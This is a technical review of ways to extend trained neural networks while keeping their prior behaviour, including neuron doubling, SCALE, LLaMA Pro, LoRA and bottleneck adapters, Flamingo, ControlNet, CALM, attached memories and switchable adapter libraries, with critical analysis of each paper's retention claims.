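Adila and colleagues wanted to add weights that build on what the base model has learned without changing its output at first. They copied every neuron in each feed-forward network and halved the outgoing weights of both the originals and the copies, as Net2Net does for a neuron that appears twice.

The default version, G-Freeze, trains only the copies' incoming and outgoing weights. G-Train trains the whole up-projection, including the original half, and freezes the whole down-projection. Adila and colleagues designed G-Train for tasks, such as mathematics, that seem to need larger changes. They froze the down-projection because earlier work had suggested that it stores factual knowledge.

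Freezing the original neurons gives only partial protection in this design, because trainable copies now produce half of the feed-forward network's output, all of which came from the original neurons before the expansion. For example, the second neuron of the small network described earlier has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of −0.25, so for $x = 2$ it contributes −1.5. After doubling, the original and the copy contribute −0.75 each. If training lowers the copy's incoming weight to 2, the copy contributes −0.5 and the total becomes −1.25.

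Deleting the copy at this point leaves −0.75, which is half the base model's value. To restore the base model, an engineer has to delete all the copies and double the outgoing weights that remain. Halving and doubling normally cause no rounding error, so G-Freeze is removable with this extra step. G-Train is not removable, because it overwrites the original incoming weights.

Adila and colleagues tested the method on Gemma3-1B with four new tasks:

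- translating noisy English text into French
- judging whether one scientific statement follows from another (entailment)
- answering science questions
- solving mathematical word problems

G-Freeze learned these tasks about as well as full fine-tuning or better, though G-Train outperformed G-Freeze on mathematics. The new weights equalled about 60% of the base model's parameters. Expanding only nine or ten layers worked as well as expanding all of them and reduced the new weights to about 30%.

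Expanding the model trains fewer weights than full fine-tuning, which the paper presents as a saving. But the expanded model stays 60% or 30% larger and takes more compute to run, whereas full fine-tuning leaves the model the same size. Choosing the ten layers also required a preliminary run of full fine-tuning to find where the weights moved most.

### Whether doubling eliminates forgetting

Adila and colleagues conclude that their method "completely eliminates catastrophic forgetting". But their only retention test is WinoGrande, which doesn't measure whether the model still writes code, follows instructions or refuses harmful requests. They also report a gradual decline with G-Train on mathematics as they expanded more layers, so one of their variants does forget.

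The high learning rate also makes full fine-tuning a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model of similar size at a hundredth of that rate. Adila and colleagues chose the number of steps for each task based on when full fine-tuning converged, but they didn't look for the learning rate at which full fine-tuning forgets least. Their results therefore show that G-Freeze tolerates a high learning rate much better than full fine-tuning does.

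Adila and colleagues also compared each trained model with the base model using function vectors, which summarise the contributions of the attention heads most important to a task. A similarity of 1 means that the two models' vectors point in the same direction. For entailment, the similarity was 0.95 with their method and 0.28 with full fine-tuning. For translation, the figures were 0.76 and 0.58. This supports the claim that doubling disturbs the old computation less than full fine-tuning does, at least at this learning rate. But doubling still changed the internal computation, since only five of the ten most important heads on each task were the same as in the base model, compared with two or three after full fine-tuning.

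The severe forgetting that Adila and colleagues found with zero-initialised layers is harder to interpret. They attribute the difference to copying, which gives the new weights a useful starting point, but their copying method also widens existing layers, whereas the zero-initialised one adds whole layers. In the legal experiment in *LLAMA PRO*, adding more layers did not lead to more forgetting, perhaps partly because the learning rate was a fifth of the one Adila and colleagues used.

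When all the weights could train, the zero-initialised layers learned the new task badly. Adila and colleagues also tried enlarging attention, by adding heads or making each head bigger. Both did worse than doubling the feed-forward networks, and combining the two kinds of expansion brought no further benefit.

### Widening every matrix

The doubled networks of Adila and colleagues still write to the old residual stream, so any change in the trained copies' output reaches every later layer. Lee and colleagues designed SCALE to prevent this. They lengthen the stream by adding a new part $X^{up}$ to the old part $X$, and they add three blocks of new weights around each frozen matrix $W$. $W^{21}$ carries information from the old part to the new, $W^{22}$ works within the new part, and $W^{12}$ would let the new part write to the old. In attention, the new dimensions form separate heads, because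 lengthening the queries and keys of an old head would change its comparisons.

As long as $W^{12}$ stays at zero, the other new blocks can start at any values. Lee and colleagues compared several choices and found that the new part learned best when $W^{21}$ started as a compressed version of $W$ and $W^{22}$ started at zero. Random values in $W^{21}$ worked less well. As with the copied neurons in Gemma, new weights learned more when they started from old ones.

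SCALE has three versions. SCALE-Preserve holds $W^{12}$ at zero in every layer throughout training. SCALE-Adapt starts $W^{12}$ at zero but trains it, which allows the old computation to use what the new part has learned. In the main experiment, it trains $W^{12}$ in all layers except the lowest three. SCALE-Route computes the old part's next-token scores twice, once with the trained $W^{12}$ and once with $W^{12}$ set to zero. If the two sets of scores differ by more than a fixed threshold, it uses the SCALE-Adapt output. Otherwise, it averages them and adds the new part's scores from the path without $W^{12}$.

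### What the SCALE theorem leaves out

Lee and colleagues prove that the old function survives whenever $W^{12}$ is zero, but they prove it for a much simpler network than a transformer. Each layer in the proof computes

$$X_\ell = (W_\ell + I)\,X_{\ell-1},$$

where $I$ leaves the vector unchanged. This network has no attention, no nonlinear function and no normalisation. Separate heads and separate neurons extend the argument to attention and feed-forward networks fairly easily. Normalisation is more difficult. If the widened model normalises both parts together, any change in the size of the new part rescales the old entries, and with them the input to every frozen matrix, even when $W^{12}$ is exactly zero. Suppose that the old entries are 3 and 4 and the new ones are both zero. The root mean square is 2.5. If training turns the new entries into 3 and 4 as well, it rises to 3.54, and the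 normalised old entries shrink by 29%. An engineer can avoid this by normalising the old part using only its own entries.

The written description of SCALE does not specify which kind of normalisation the method uses. In the SCALE-Preserve experiment, the old part of the final hidden vector kept its direction throughout training. This suggests that either Lee and colleagues normalised the parts separately or the new entries stayed too small to matter. Anyone who wants the guarantee would have to check the code.

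Lee and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far the final vector can move when $W^{12}$ is held at zero only in the lower layers. This limit grows exponentially as fewer layers are protected. They conclude that forgetting itself grows exponentially, but an upper limit can't show this because the actual movement may be far below it. The derivation also treats the output of the protected layers as fixed, although $W^{21}$ and $W^{22}$ keep training there and change the new part. In their experiments, forgetting did rise steeply as they protected fewer layers, which is better evidence than the formula.

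### SCALE on Korean text

For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on a Korean web corpus of 60 billion tokens. They left out all English text because even a little would act as replay and hide differences between the methods. SCALE lengthened the residual stream by 256 entries and widened the feed-forward networks by 1,024 neurons. LLaMA Pro added four layers to the original sixteen, and LoRA had a similar number of trainable parameters. The table gives average accuracy on five English tests and three Korean ones, with no worked examples in the prompt.

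| Model | English average | Korean average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B before training | 47.14 | 51.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.79 | 57.21 |
| LoRA | 42.59 | 57.25 |
| Fine-tuning with the lowest three layers frozen | 42.44 | 54.67 |
| LLaMA Pro | 44.55 | 55.81 |
| SCALE-Preserve | 46.09 | 53.14 |
| SCALE-Adapt | 46.15 | 55.09 |
| SCALE-Route | 46.49 | 55.50 |

All the SCALE versions kept more English than LLaMA Pro, and LLaMA Pro kept more than full fine-tuning. The order for Korean was nearly the reverse. SCALE-Preserve lost about one point of English but gained only two points of Korean, a third of what full fine-tuning gained. SCALE-Route lost less English and gained over four points of Korean, slightly less than LLaMA Pro. The paper concludes that SCALE matches or improves learning of the new language. That holds for perplexity on Korean text, which was almost the same for every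 method except SCALE-Preserve, but not for these test scores.

Lee and colleagues chose learning rates so that the models would learn Korean about equally well: $10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning and LoRA, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for LLaMA Pro and $10^{-3}$ for SCALE. This makes the comparison fairer than using a single rate for all methods, and the rate for full fine-tuning was low. But they report one score per method without error bars, so the differences of less than half a point between the SCALE versions don't show which of them retains most.

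About half of the drop in English performance from full fine-tuning came from MMLU, where accuracy fell from 36.8% to 26.0%. MMLU has four options per question, so this is close to the 25% expected from guessing. LLaMA Pro still scored 34.4% on MMLU and lost more on tests of common sense.

### Why SCALE-Preserve still lost English

SCALE-Preserve is meant to keep the old stream fixed, yet its English average fell by a point and its MMLU score by three. The loss can arise at the very end of the network, where the model adds the new part's token scores to the old part's:

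$$W_{out}X + W_{out}^{up}X^{up}.$$

Like $W^{12}$ in the earlier layers, $W_{out}^{up}$ lets the new part affect an old result. Holding it at zero would protect the output completely, but then nothing the new part learned could affect a prediction.

Suppose that for an English question the old part gives the right answer a score of 5.0 and a wrong one 4.6. If the new part adds 0.1 and 0.7, the totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the wrong answer now scores higher. The token probabilities stay the same only if the new part adds an equal amount to every token's score. Training on Korean does not enforce this for English text.

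This makes SCALE-Preserve easy to undo. With separate normalisation, an engineer who ignores the new part's scores gets exactly the base model's output. In ordinary use, how much of its prior behaviour the model keeps depends on what the new part adds, and can only be measured by testing.

### Learning new biographies

Lee and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They trained Pythia-160M, a small research model, on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about 50,000 of them. After extending the model, they taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people and tracked its accuracy on the old questions, counting an answer as correct if its first token was right.

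LLaMA Pro, with sixteen layers instead of twelve, and full fine-tuning both fell to about 15% on the old questions after 200 steps. SCALE-Route stayed at 100% for the first 4,000 steps, then declined to 36.9% by the end. In this test it trained $W^{12}$ only in the last layer, so the old part of the stream was protected until that layer.

A final accuracy of 36.9% is a large loss, though much better than the alternatives. The speed of the decline is also hard to compare, because SCALE-Route learned the new answers gradually while it lost the old ones, and part of its early advantage may come from learning more slowly. When accuracy collapses within 200 steps, the model may have lost the link between the questions and its knowledge more than the knowledge itself, an effect called spurious forgetting.

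### Why LLaMA Pro did better in its own tests

LLaMA Pro gained 0.3 points on general tests in its own experiment on code and mathematics, but lost 2.6 points in the Korean experiment. Neither the number of new layers nor the learning rate explains the difference, because both experiments added one new layer for every four old ones and used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

The most likely explanation is the training data. Much of the mathematics corpus in *LLAMA PRO* consists of scientific papers and web pages in English, so the new layers trained on text similar to what the base model had learned from. The general tests include school science and academic subjects, and the scores on these two rose the most, by about one point each. The Korean corpus did not give the new layers this kind of training. The legal experiment falls between the two, since its text was in English but had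 little to do with most of the test subjects, and the model lost 1.6 points.

Other differences may have contributed. LLaMA2-7B is several times larger than Llama-3.2-1B. The tests in *LLAMA PRO* put up to 25 worked examples in the prompt, which can show a model the expected answer format, while Lee and colleagues gave none. None of these studies trained the same base model on both kinds of data, so these explanations remain untested.

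The researchers also applied the method to Mistral-7B, with a tenth of the learning rate. The average score on the same five tests rose from 65.5 to 66.7. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while MMLU fell from 62.7 to 60.6. One ability can therefore decline while the average improves, even with related data and a low learning rate.

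### Depth compared with width

Widening the stream can protect the old layers' inputs, because new weights can write to the added part of the stream. An inserted layer must write to the part the old layers read to have any effect. Among added layers, only those at the very top leave the old layers' inputs unchanged, and they learned less in the legal experiment. Lee and colleagues widened the stream, whereas Adila and colleagues widened only the inside of each feed-forward network. The good retention in G-Freeze therefore can't come from isolating the old computation.

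Two teams directly compared widening with inserting layers, and both found that inserted layers retained less of the model's prior behaviour, but each team was proposing a width method. Lee and colleagues' comparison is stronger because they adjusted the learning rates, but it covers only one small model and one language, plus a smaller model trained on invented facts. Neither team tested its method on the code and mathematics data where LLaMA Pro had done well. For a developer whose new data resembles the old, the evidence doesn't show that widening is worth the extra work.

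SCALE also takes more work than inserting layers. Inserted layers have the same shape as the old ones, so existing software can usually run the extended model once the number of layers is updated. SCALE changes the size of every matrix, requires new heads in fixed multiples, and keeps its guarantee only if the normalisation is right.

Isolating the old part from the new one also limits learning. Within SCALE, the version with the strictest protection learned the least Korean. Letting the new part feed into the old one in most layers raised the Korean average by two points without lowering the English average. Lee and colleagues found that this was safer in attention than in the feed-forward networks, where training $W^{12}$ led to much higher perplexity on English text. A designer may therefore do better to let the new part affect the old one in a few well-chosen places than to prevent it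 entirely.

### Growing a model from its first layers

Freezing old layers can also be part of pretraining. Bochkov (2025), in *Growing Transformers*, trained a three-layer model, froze it, stacked three new layers on top and trained only those and the matrix that produces the token scores. He repeated this until the model had nine layers. The token vectors stayed fixed from the beginning. In one version they came from the appearance of the characters, and in another from a 16-digit binary code for each token's number.

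The aim was to save memory, because an optimiser stores additional numbers for every weight it trains. At the last stage the grown model had 105.0 million trainable parameters, compared with 180.5 million for a nine-layer model that used the same fixed character vectors but trained all its layers at once. The grown model's final perplexity was 4.12, against 3.71 for the model trained all at once. A model grown with ordinary learned token vectors, frozen after the first stage, reached 4.04, so growth did not require the fixed vectors. Each figure comes from a single run.

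Bochkov's new layers start with random weights, so each addition changes the output and the error jumps before recovering. This jump matters little when training continues on the same data. The nine-layer comparison did continue on the same data, so it doesn't test whether the model would retain an old task while learning a new one. Every stage also retrains the matrix that produces the scores, so deleting the newest layers would restore the earlier model only if someone had saved an earlier copy of the matrix.

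The experiment is more informative about the limits of freezing. Later training can't revise a frozen early layer that suits the deeper model poorly, and Bochkov notes that longer schedules can make the network increasingly rigid. In a 16-layer run on 68.9 billion tokens, he therefore added stages that trained LoRA adapters across all the layers. The final model scored 28.9% on MMLU, a few points above guessing. He presents the run as a sign that such growth remains possible, but says that training the whole model together is still better for quality when memory allows.

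### OpenAI Five

The longest-running example of repeated enlargement is OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It learned by playing against itself from June 2018 to April 2019 and beat the world champions shortly before training ended. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe how they kept training one network of about 159 million parameters while its design and the game changed.

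The developers added observations and actions as they supported more of the game, experimented with the network's architecture, and had to keep up with the publisher's updates to the rules. Any of these changes could make the old weights the wrong size or give an input a new meaning. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too slow and expensive, so they modified the trained network in place, which they called surgery. They performed more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed.

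When the game's inputs and actions stayed the same, they required the new network to give every action the same probability as the old one in every situation. They could also meet this condition exactly when they enlarged layers or added observations. For added observations, giving the new inputs weights of zero is enough. When a change to the game made an exact match impossible, they aimed for a network that played about as well as before.

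Surgery let the developers move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the champions, which they could not have done if they had needed to train a new agent.

To check the method, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent called Rerun from scratch in the final environment. Rerun used about 20% of OpenAI Five's computing resources and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. Preserving skill through every change had therefore not produced the strongest player that the final design allowed.

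The result doesn't show that the surgeries damaged the network, because Rerun trained under the final rules and with the final design throughout, while OpenAI Five spent much of its training on earlier versions. The developers also needed those ten months to arrive at Rerun's design. Training from scratch after each of twenty surgeries, with the resources Rerun used each time, would have taken about four times the resources of the whole original run.

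OpenAI Five also had an easier standard to meet than most extended language models. Its developers wanted it to keep winning and were happy for training to replace old tactics with better ones. Win rate measures that well, but it would not show whether the agent still responded to a particular situation as it had before. Developers need to know this when users or safety tests depend on a specific earlier behaviour.

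## Attaching separate modules to a frozen network

Engineers can also leave a trained network at its original size and attach a separate module to it. The module computes a result from some of the network's internal values and, in most designs, adds it back to the network. Several modules can share one base model, and each can be small. Freezing the base model is no stronger a guarantee of prior behaviour here than it is with added layers.

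### Parallel columns

A module that never writes into the old network can't disturb it. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, used this principle to train agents on one video game after another. Each game gets its own network, called a column. They trained the first column, froze it and put a second one with random starting weights beside it. Each layer of the new column reads the layer below it and also the matching layer of every older column. If $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$ in the first column and $b_i$ is the output of the same layer in the second, the second column computes

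$$b_i = \sigma\big(W_i\,b_{i-1} + U_i\,a_{i-1}\big),$$

where $W_i$ holds the column's own weights and $U_i$ brings in features from the first column. A third column has one such extra term for each of the two older columns.

The first column receives nothing from the second, so its output for a given input stays the same however long the second column trains, and there is no need to measure its retention.

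Rusu and colleagues measured how much the old features helped by expressing the average score during training as a percentage of the average score of a new network trained on the same game. On variants of the game Pong, two-column networks averaged 209%, compared with 181% for fully fine-tuning the first network. On a random selection of Atari games, the two methods were almost equal, at 132% and 133%, but fine-tuning overwrote the network that played the earlier game. Two-column networks with random frozen weights in the first column reached only 134% on Pong and 96% on Atari, so most of the benefit came from learned features rather than the extra size.

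The method needs more memory and computation with each task, because each task adds another network, or column, and running the newest column requires running all the older ones. Rusu and colleagues found that new columns used only a fraction of their added capacity, and that this fraction shrank as the number of columns grew.

The system also needs a way to choose which column answers. In the experiments, the developers knew which game the agent was playing, but a chatbot's inputs don't come labelled by task. Suppose the developer who wanted to add Korean to an English model trains a Korean column and uses a language detector to choose between the two. A user then asks, in English, for help with a letter in Korean. If the detector picks the Korean column, the user doesn't get the base model's answer, although the base column could still produce it exactly. The system is therefore guaranteed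 to keep its prior behaviour only on inputs that the detector sends to the base column.

### Bottleneck adapters and LoRA

Copying a whole network for each task is impractical for large language models. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, instead put small adapters inside BERT. Each adapter reads the output $h$ of an attention or feed-forward part, compresses it to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result to the original length:

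$$h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}\,h).$$

This design is called a bottleneck adapter because of its narrow middle. If $h$ has 4,096 entries and the middle has 64, the two matrices contain 524,288 weights. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the adapters scored within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning while adding new parameters equal to 3.6% of BERT's for each task.

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021, attaches to a single weight matrix. It reads the same input $x$ as the old matrix $W$ and adds to that matrix's output:

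$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx.$$

Here $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them again, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. $B$ starts at zero, so attaching the adapter does not initially change the network's output. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, less than 0.8% as many.

The low rank restricts the directions in which LoRA can act. With $r = 16$, the matrix $A$ maps at least 4,080 of the 4,096 independent input directions to zero, so an input made up only of those directions produces exactly the same output as before. But real inputs from old tasks rarely lie entirely within those directions, and ordinary training is not designed to favour directions that are absent from old tasks' inputs. Low rank also doesn't limit the size of the change.

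LoRA has no nonlinear function between its two matrices, so an engineer can compute their product and add it to $W$ permanently. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the base model. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged this way, because no single matrix can reproduce its nonlinear step.

### Connecting a second network

Some modules give the base model information it could not otherwise receive. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) connects a frozen image encoder, which turns pictures into vectors, to a frozen language model. A trainable module condenses the encoder's output into 64 vectors per image or video. New blocks between the language model's layers then use cross-attention, in which the text stream supplies the queries and these vectors supply the keys and values. Each block also contains a feed-forward layer, and gates that start at zero control what the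 block adds to the text stream.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, treats Flamingo as the template for this kind of design and describes it as adding visual information "without disturbing the pretrained language model". The old weights do stay the same, as does the output before training. Once the gates open, however, the new blocks can also change answers to plain text. Without an image, cross-attention has nothing to attend to, but the feed-forward layer takes the text stream as input and can still add to it. Engineers who want the base model's exact answers on plain text have to skip the new blocks.

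Alayrac and colleagues tested the effects of the gates and the freezing on the smallest Flamingo model. Removing the gates lowered the overall score on five image and video benchmarks from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable. Training the language model's weights along with the new ones lowered the score to 62.7. Alayrac and colleagues attribute this drop to forgetting, which is plausible because answering questions about images takes knowledge that the model learned from text. But since every benchmark involved images or video, the comparison doesn't show how much the model's answers to plain text changed.

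*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets users of the image generator Stable Diffusion specify a pose or an outline. ControlNet freezes the generator and adds a trainable copy of its first half. The copy takes in the unfinished picture and the pose or outline, and its outputs go into the second half of the frozen generator. The connections into and out of the copy are convolutions (small filters that slide over the image) whose weights start at zero.

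Two connections in a row that both start at zero would normally prevent learning. Here the copy also receives the unfinished picture directly, so its output isn't zero and the outgoing connection can start to learn. When Zhang and colleagues started the connections with random weights instead, quality dropped to about that of a much smaller module without copied weights. They concluded that the initial noise had destroyed the copy's pretrained abilities.

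*LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) connects two frozen language models with a method called CALM. New cross-attention modules take queries from a large general model and keys and values from a small specialised one, then add their output to the large model's residual stream. With a small model trained on low-resource languages, the large model improved by up to 13 percentage points on tasks such as translation into English. With one trained on code, it showed a relative improvement of 40% on code tasks. A drawback is that both models have to run.

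The abstract of *LLM Augmented LLMs* says the method preserves existing capabilities because the original weights are unchanged. Unchanged weights don't guarantee this because, as with Flamingo, the cross-attention output is added to the large model's residual stream on old tasks too.

### What it takes to remove a module

All these modules can come off again, but the work involved differs.

| Module | What it reads | Where it writes | How to restore the base model |
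|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel column | The input and the older columns' features | Its own output | Use the old column |
| Bottleneck adapter | The output of an attention or feed-forward part | The same output | Skip the adapter and restore any retrained normalisation weights |
| LoRA, unmerged | The input of an old matrix | That matrix's output | Skip the added term |
| LoRA, merged | The input of an old matrix | The old matrix itself | Reload the old weights, or subtract a saved copy of the update |
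| Flamingo's blocks | The text stream and image vectors | The text stream | Set the gates to zero or skip the blocks |
| ControlNet | The unfinished picture and the control image | The second half of the generator | Skip the added terms |
| CALM | Both models' hidden vectors | The large model's stream | Skip the added terms |

The entry for bottleneck adapters includes normalisation because Houlsby and colleagues trained new normalisation weights for each task alongside the adapters. Deleting only the adapters would leave those new weights in the original network, a combination no one had tested.

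A merged LoRA adapter is the hardest module to remove. Someone who has only the merged weights can't tell which part of each number came from the base model. Subtracting a saved copy of the update may not restore the original weights exactly, because of rounding. For example, if a computer stores three significant digits, adding an update of 0.987 to a weight of 0.124 gives 1.111, which the computer stores as 1.11. Subtracting the update then gives 0.123 instead of 0.124. Keeping a copy of the original weights avoids this problem.

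Switching off an unmerged adapter in the middle of a conversation restores the base model as a function, but the adapter can still affect later replies. Language models save the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and those saved while the adapter was on still contain its influence. *WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recomputes them whenever it changes adapters. The text that the adapter wrote also stays in the conversation, so the base model may be continuing a conversation that it would never have produced.

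### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Removing a module also removes the new skill, so developers need to know how well the base model keeps its abilities with the module switched on. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning by training Llama 2 models on code and mathematics. With typical ranks, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the models' performance on tests of common sense and school science. Reproducing the weight changes from full fine-tuning would have taken 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank.

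LoRA does not always learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. In the SCALE experiment, it learned as much Korean as full fine-tuning and lost as much English. This suggests that LoRA forgot less in earlier experiments partly because it learned less. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Marek and colleagues found a case where LoRA learned less and forgot more.

More recent results from Shi and colleagues fit the older pattern. They trained Qwen3-32B for deep research, in which a model plans an investigation, searches the web and writes an answer. They compared full fine-tuning with a single LoRA adapter of rank 128 (about 1.1 billion parameters). They also trained separate adapters for planning, searching and writing, and either switched between them in a fixed order or merged them into one. The table shows average accuracy on eight research benchmarks and the relative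 change on three tests of abilities the model already had: MMLU-Pro (academic questions), IFEval (following instructions about format) and HumanEval.

| Model | Research average | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with prompting only | 33.1% | – | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8% | −20.0% | −19.5% | −6.9% |
| Single LoRA | 38.7% | −1.2% | −3.8% | −5.4% |
| Separate adapters, switched | 45.5% | +1.6% | −4.5% | −2.7% |
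| Separate adapters, merged (DARE-TIES) | 35.4% | −0.6% | −4.6% | −1.3% |

The single adapter learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot much less. But full fine-tuning also ran for five epochs (passes through the data) and the single adapter for three, with different batch sizes, learning rates and software. Shi and colleagues did not look for the settings at which full fine-tuning forgets least, so the 20% loss on MMLU-Pro may reflect the settings of that run more than full fine-tuning in general. None of these tests covers refusals of harmful requests, which adapters and image encoders can also weaken.

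The switched adapters scored highest on the research benchmarks while keeping most of the older abilities. They still lost 4.5% on IFEval, more than the single adapter did, although every original weight was frozen. They beat full fine-tuning by 2.7 points on the research benchmarks, but each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the evidence that they learned more is not very strong.

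Adapter placement can also affect forgetting. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, added Galician, Swahili and Urdu to existing models without any of the original training data. They attached LoRA only to some of the first and last layers, because earlier work had found evidence that multilingual models convert text from its original language in the early layers, process it in a form close to English in the middle, and convert it back near the end. A new language should therefore need changes mainly in the first and last layers.

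The layer-selective method gave the best overall balance between keeping the old languages and learning the new ones, and it learned the new languages about as well as LoRA applied to every layer. The frozen middle layers still receive changed inputs from the adapted early layers, so the result doesn't come from isolating them. It may depend on how well the adapted early layers convert the new language into the form that the middle layers already use.

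### Attached memories

A module can also supply stored information instead of a new way of processing text. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a table of three million common phrases, each two to four tokens long, for each of two layers in a larger model. For every phrase, they ran the larger model once and saved one of its internal vectors. At each token, the smaller model looks up the longest stored phrase that ends there. Learned matrices convert the saved vector to the right form, a gate scales it by how well it matches the current stream, and the module adds the result to the stream. Tokens without a match use a second table, which the smaller model trains itself.

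With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, a model with this memory averaged 53.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.4% for one with only a trainable table and 52.0% for one without any memory. The benefit depended on which of the three larger models supplied the vectors. Vectors from one of them pointed in nearly the same direction for many phrases and helped very little.

Cheng and colleagues trained all these models from scratch with the memory already in place, so the experiments don't test whether a trained model keeps its behaviour when a memory is added. They propose attaching memories to trained models as future work. Their gate alone would not keep a model's outputs unchanged when the memory is attached, because the gate can get close to zero but never reach it. The matrices that produce the added vectors would also have to start at zero.

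Without the second table, however, a module that looks up exact phrases would leave the base model's output unchanged for any text that contains none of the stored phrases, even after training. Most attachments lack this protection. A table of rare medical terms would not affect the output for most ordinary text, though a single match could affect all later tokens through attention. Cheng and colleagues found that adding the second table made learning more effective, but it removes this protection because every unmatched token then receives a contribution from the memory.

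*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) adds memory to a frozen language model, Qwen3-8B, through its input. A frozen encoder turns each document in a collection into a vector. For each question, a trainable module with 194 million parameters takes all the vectors and produces sixteen "memory tokens", which go in front of the question. Qwen3-8B processes these tokens like any others. On FactKG, a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, this gave 84.3% accuracy, compared with 80.4% when the full documents were in the input instead.

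Leaving out the sixteen tokens restores the base model exactly, without changing any layer. Adding them affects the output from the start, since even all-zero tokens would take some attention away from the question. Fallahpour and colleagues list retaining all capabilities as a benefit of keeping the language model frozen. But they trained the module on examples from all eight of their main benchmarks, so the scores measure how well it works on tasks it was trained on, not whether the tokens harm performance on unrelated ones.

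A memory can also make a model worse at a task it could already do. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about short medical abstracts, the model scored 59% with memory tokens, while several methods that give it text scored 67% or more. The four abstracts in each question total only 324 tokens and would easily fit in the prompt. The language model could still read them as text, but the memory tokens apparently left out details it needed.

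### Libraries of switchable adapters

A developer who wants a model to have many skills can train a separate adapter for each and switch between them. In WeAct, the model loads or unloads an adapter by calling a tool, just as it would call a web search. In one version the model chooses when to do this, and in the other the software goes through planning, searching and writing in a fixed order. The fixed order averaged 45.5% on the research benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when the model chose.

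Shi and colleagues also trained one adapter on all three skills in turn, using all six possible orders, and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of the reference text. Later training removed 13% of what the adapter had gained in planning, 25% in searching and 49% in writing. This adapter had as many parameters as three separate ones combined, but it forgot slightly more than an adapter a third of its size. Three adapters each trained on a random mixture of the skills also forgot. Only giving each skill its own adapter prevented the loss, and the design guaranteed this because later training never changed the earlier adapters. The study used a single random seed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

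Keeping adapters separate doesn't prevent each one from forgetting its own earlier training. When Shi and colleagues trained the writing adapter further on scientific reports, its average error per token fell from 1.27 to 1.02 on the reports but rose from 0.46 to 0.50 on the original writing data. The base model and the other two adapters did not change.

Shi and colleagues also added a fourth adapter, for computing with code. Accuracy on a set of 200 science problems rose from 26.5% to 29.0%, or five problems, and the system completed one more task on an older test of 103 general tasks. It used the new adapter on only 2 of 80 tasks that needed no computation. This matters because loading a new adapter at the wrong time can cause a regression even if no old weights change. The researchers note that the choice of adapter may change as the library grows, and that they don't know how many adapters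 a model can reliably distinguish.

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks*, make larger modules with a method called GraftLLM. They fine-tune all the weights in a copy of the model on data from a stronger model, then subtract the original weights from the new ones. They compress the difference to about 10% of the model's size by dropping small entries, using low-rank approximations and storing numbers with fewer bits. The resulting module, called a SkillPack, can change every part of the network. The software applies it by adding the differences to the base weights. A router (here, a small classifier or a fixed list of task types) selects which SkillPack to load.

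Du and colleagues call this "forget-free", which is true of the stored base weights. But a loaded SkillPack approximates a fully fine-tuned model, including any forgetting the fine-tuning caused, so keeping the prior behaviour depends on the router loading the right pack. Du and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct code and then mathematics, and its scores rose on all seven tests of these skills. The tests don't measure how the model handles other tasks while a pack is loaded.

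Du and colleagues also made packs for biomedicine, finance and law from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With the right pack loaded, the model averaged 49.6%, compared with 49.7% for three separate fine-tuned models, and needed only about 30% more parameters than one model. They argue that separation is necessary because fine-tuning on one subject causes "substantial degradation" on the others. Their figures hardly support this, as the largest drop below the base model was 0.7 points.

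### Several modules at once

Two modules that each preserve a network's behaviour on their own can change it together. Suppose again that a neuron computes $\max(0, x - 1)$ and receives $x = 0$, and that two modules each add 0.6 to its input. Either module alone leaves the output at zero. With both switched on, the input is 1.2 and the output becomes 0.2, a change that testing each module separately would miss.

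With LoRA, the interference starts in the layer where the adapters act. Suppose that adapter $k$ suits the current input $h$, but an engineer adds up the updates $\Delta W_i$ of all the adapters. The layer's output then contains an extra term that adapter $k$ never encountered in training:

$$\sum_{i \neq k} \Delta W_i\, h.$$

Shi and colleagues combined their three research adapters in four ways, including this plain sum. On average, every combination predicted the text of all three skills less well than the matching adapter did alone. They ran the research benchmarks on the three combinations that compress the result to rank 64. The best averaged 35.7%, and its improvement over the base model was about a fifth of what switching achieved. It also did worse than the single adapter trained on everything together.

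The merged adapters kept most of the base model's older abilities, as the earlier table shows for one combination. That method discards many entries in each update, which could explain both the small gains in research and the small losses elsewhere. A merged model may therefore score well on retention only because merging cancelled most of the training.

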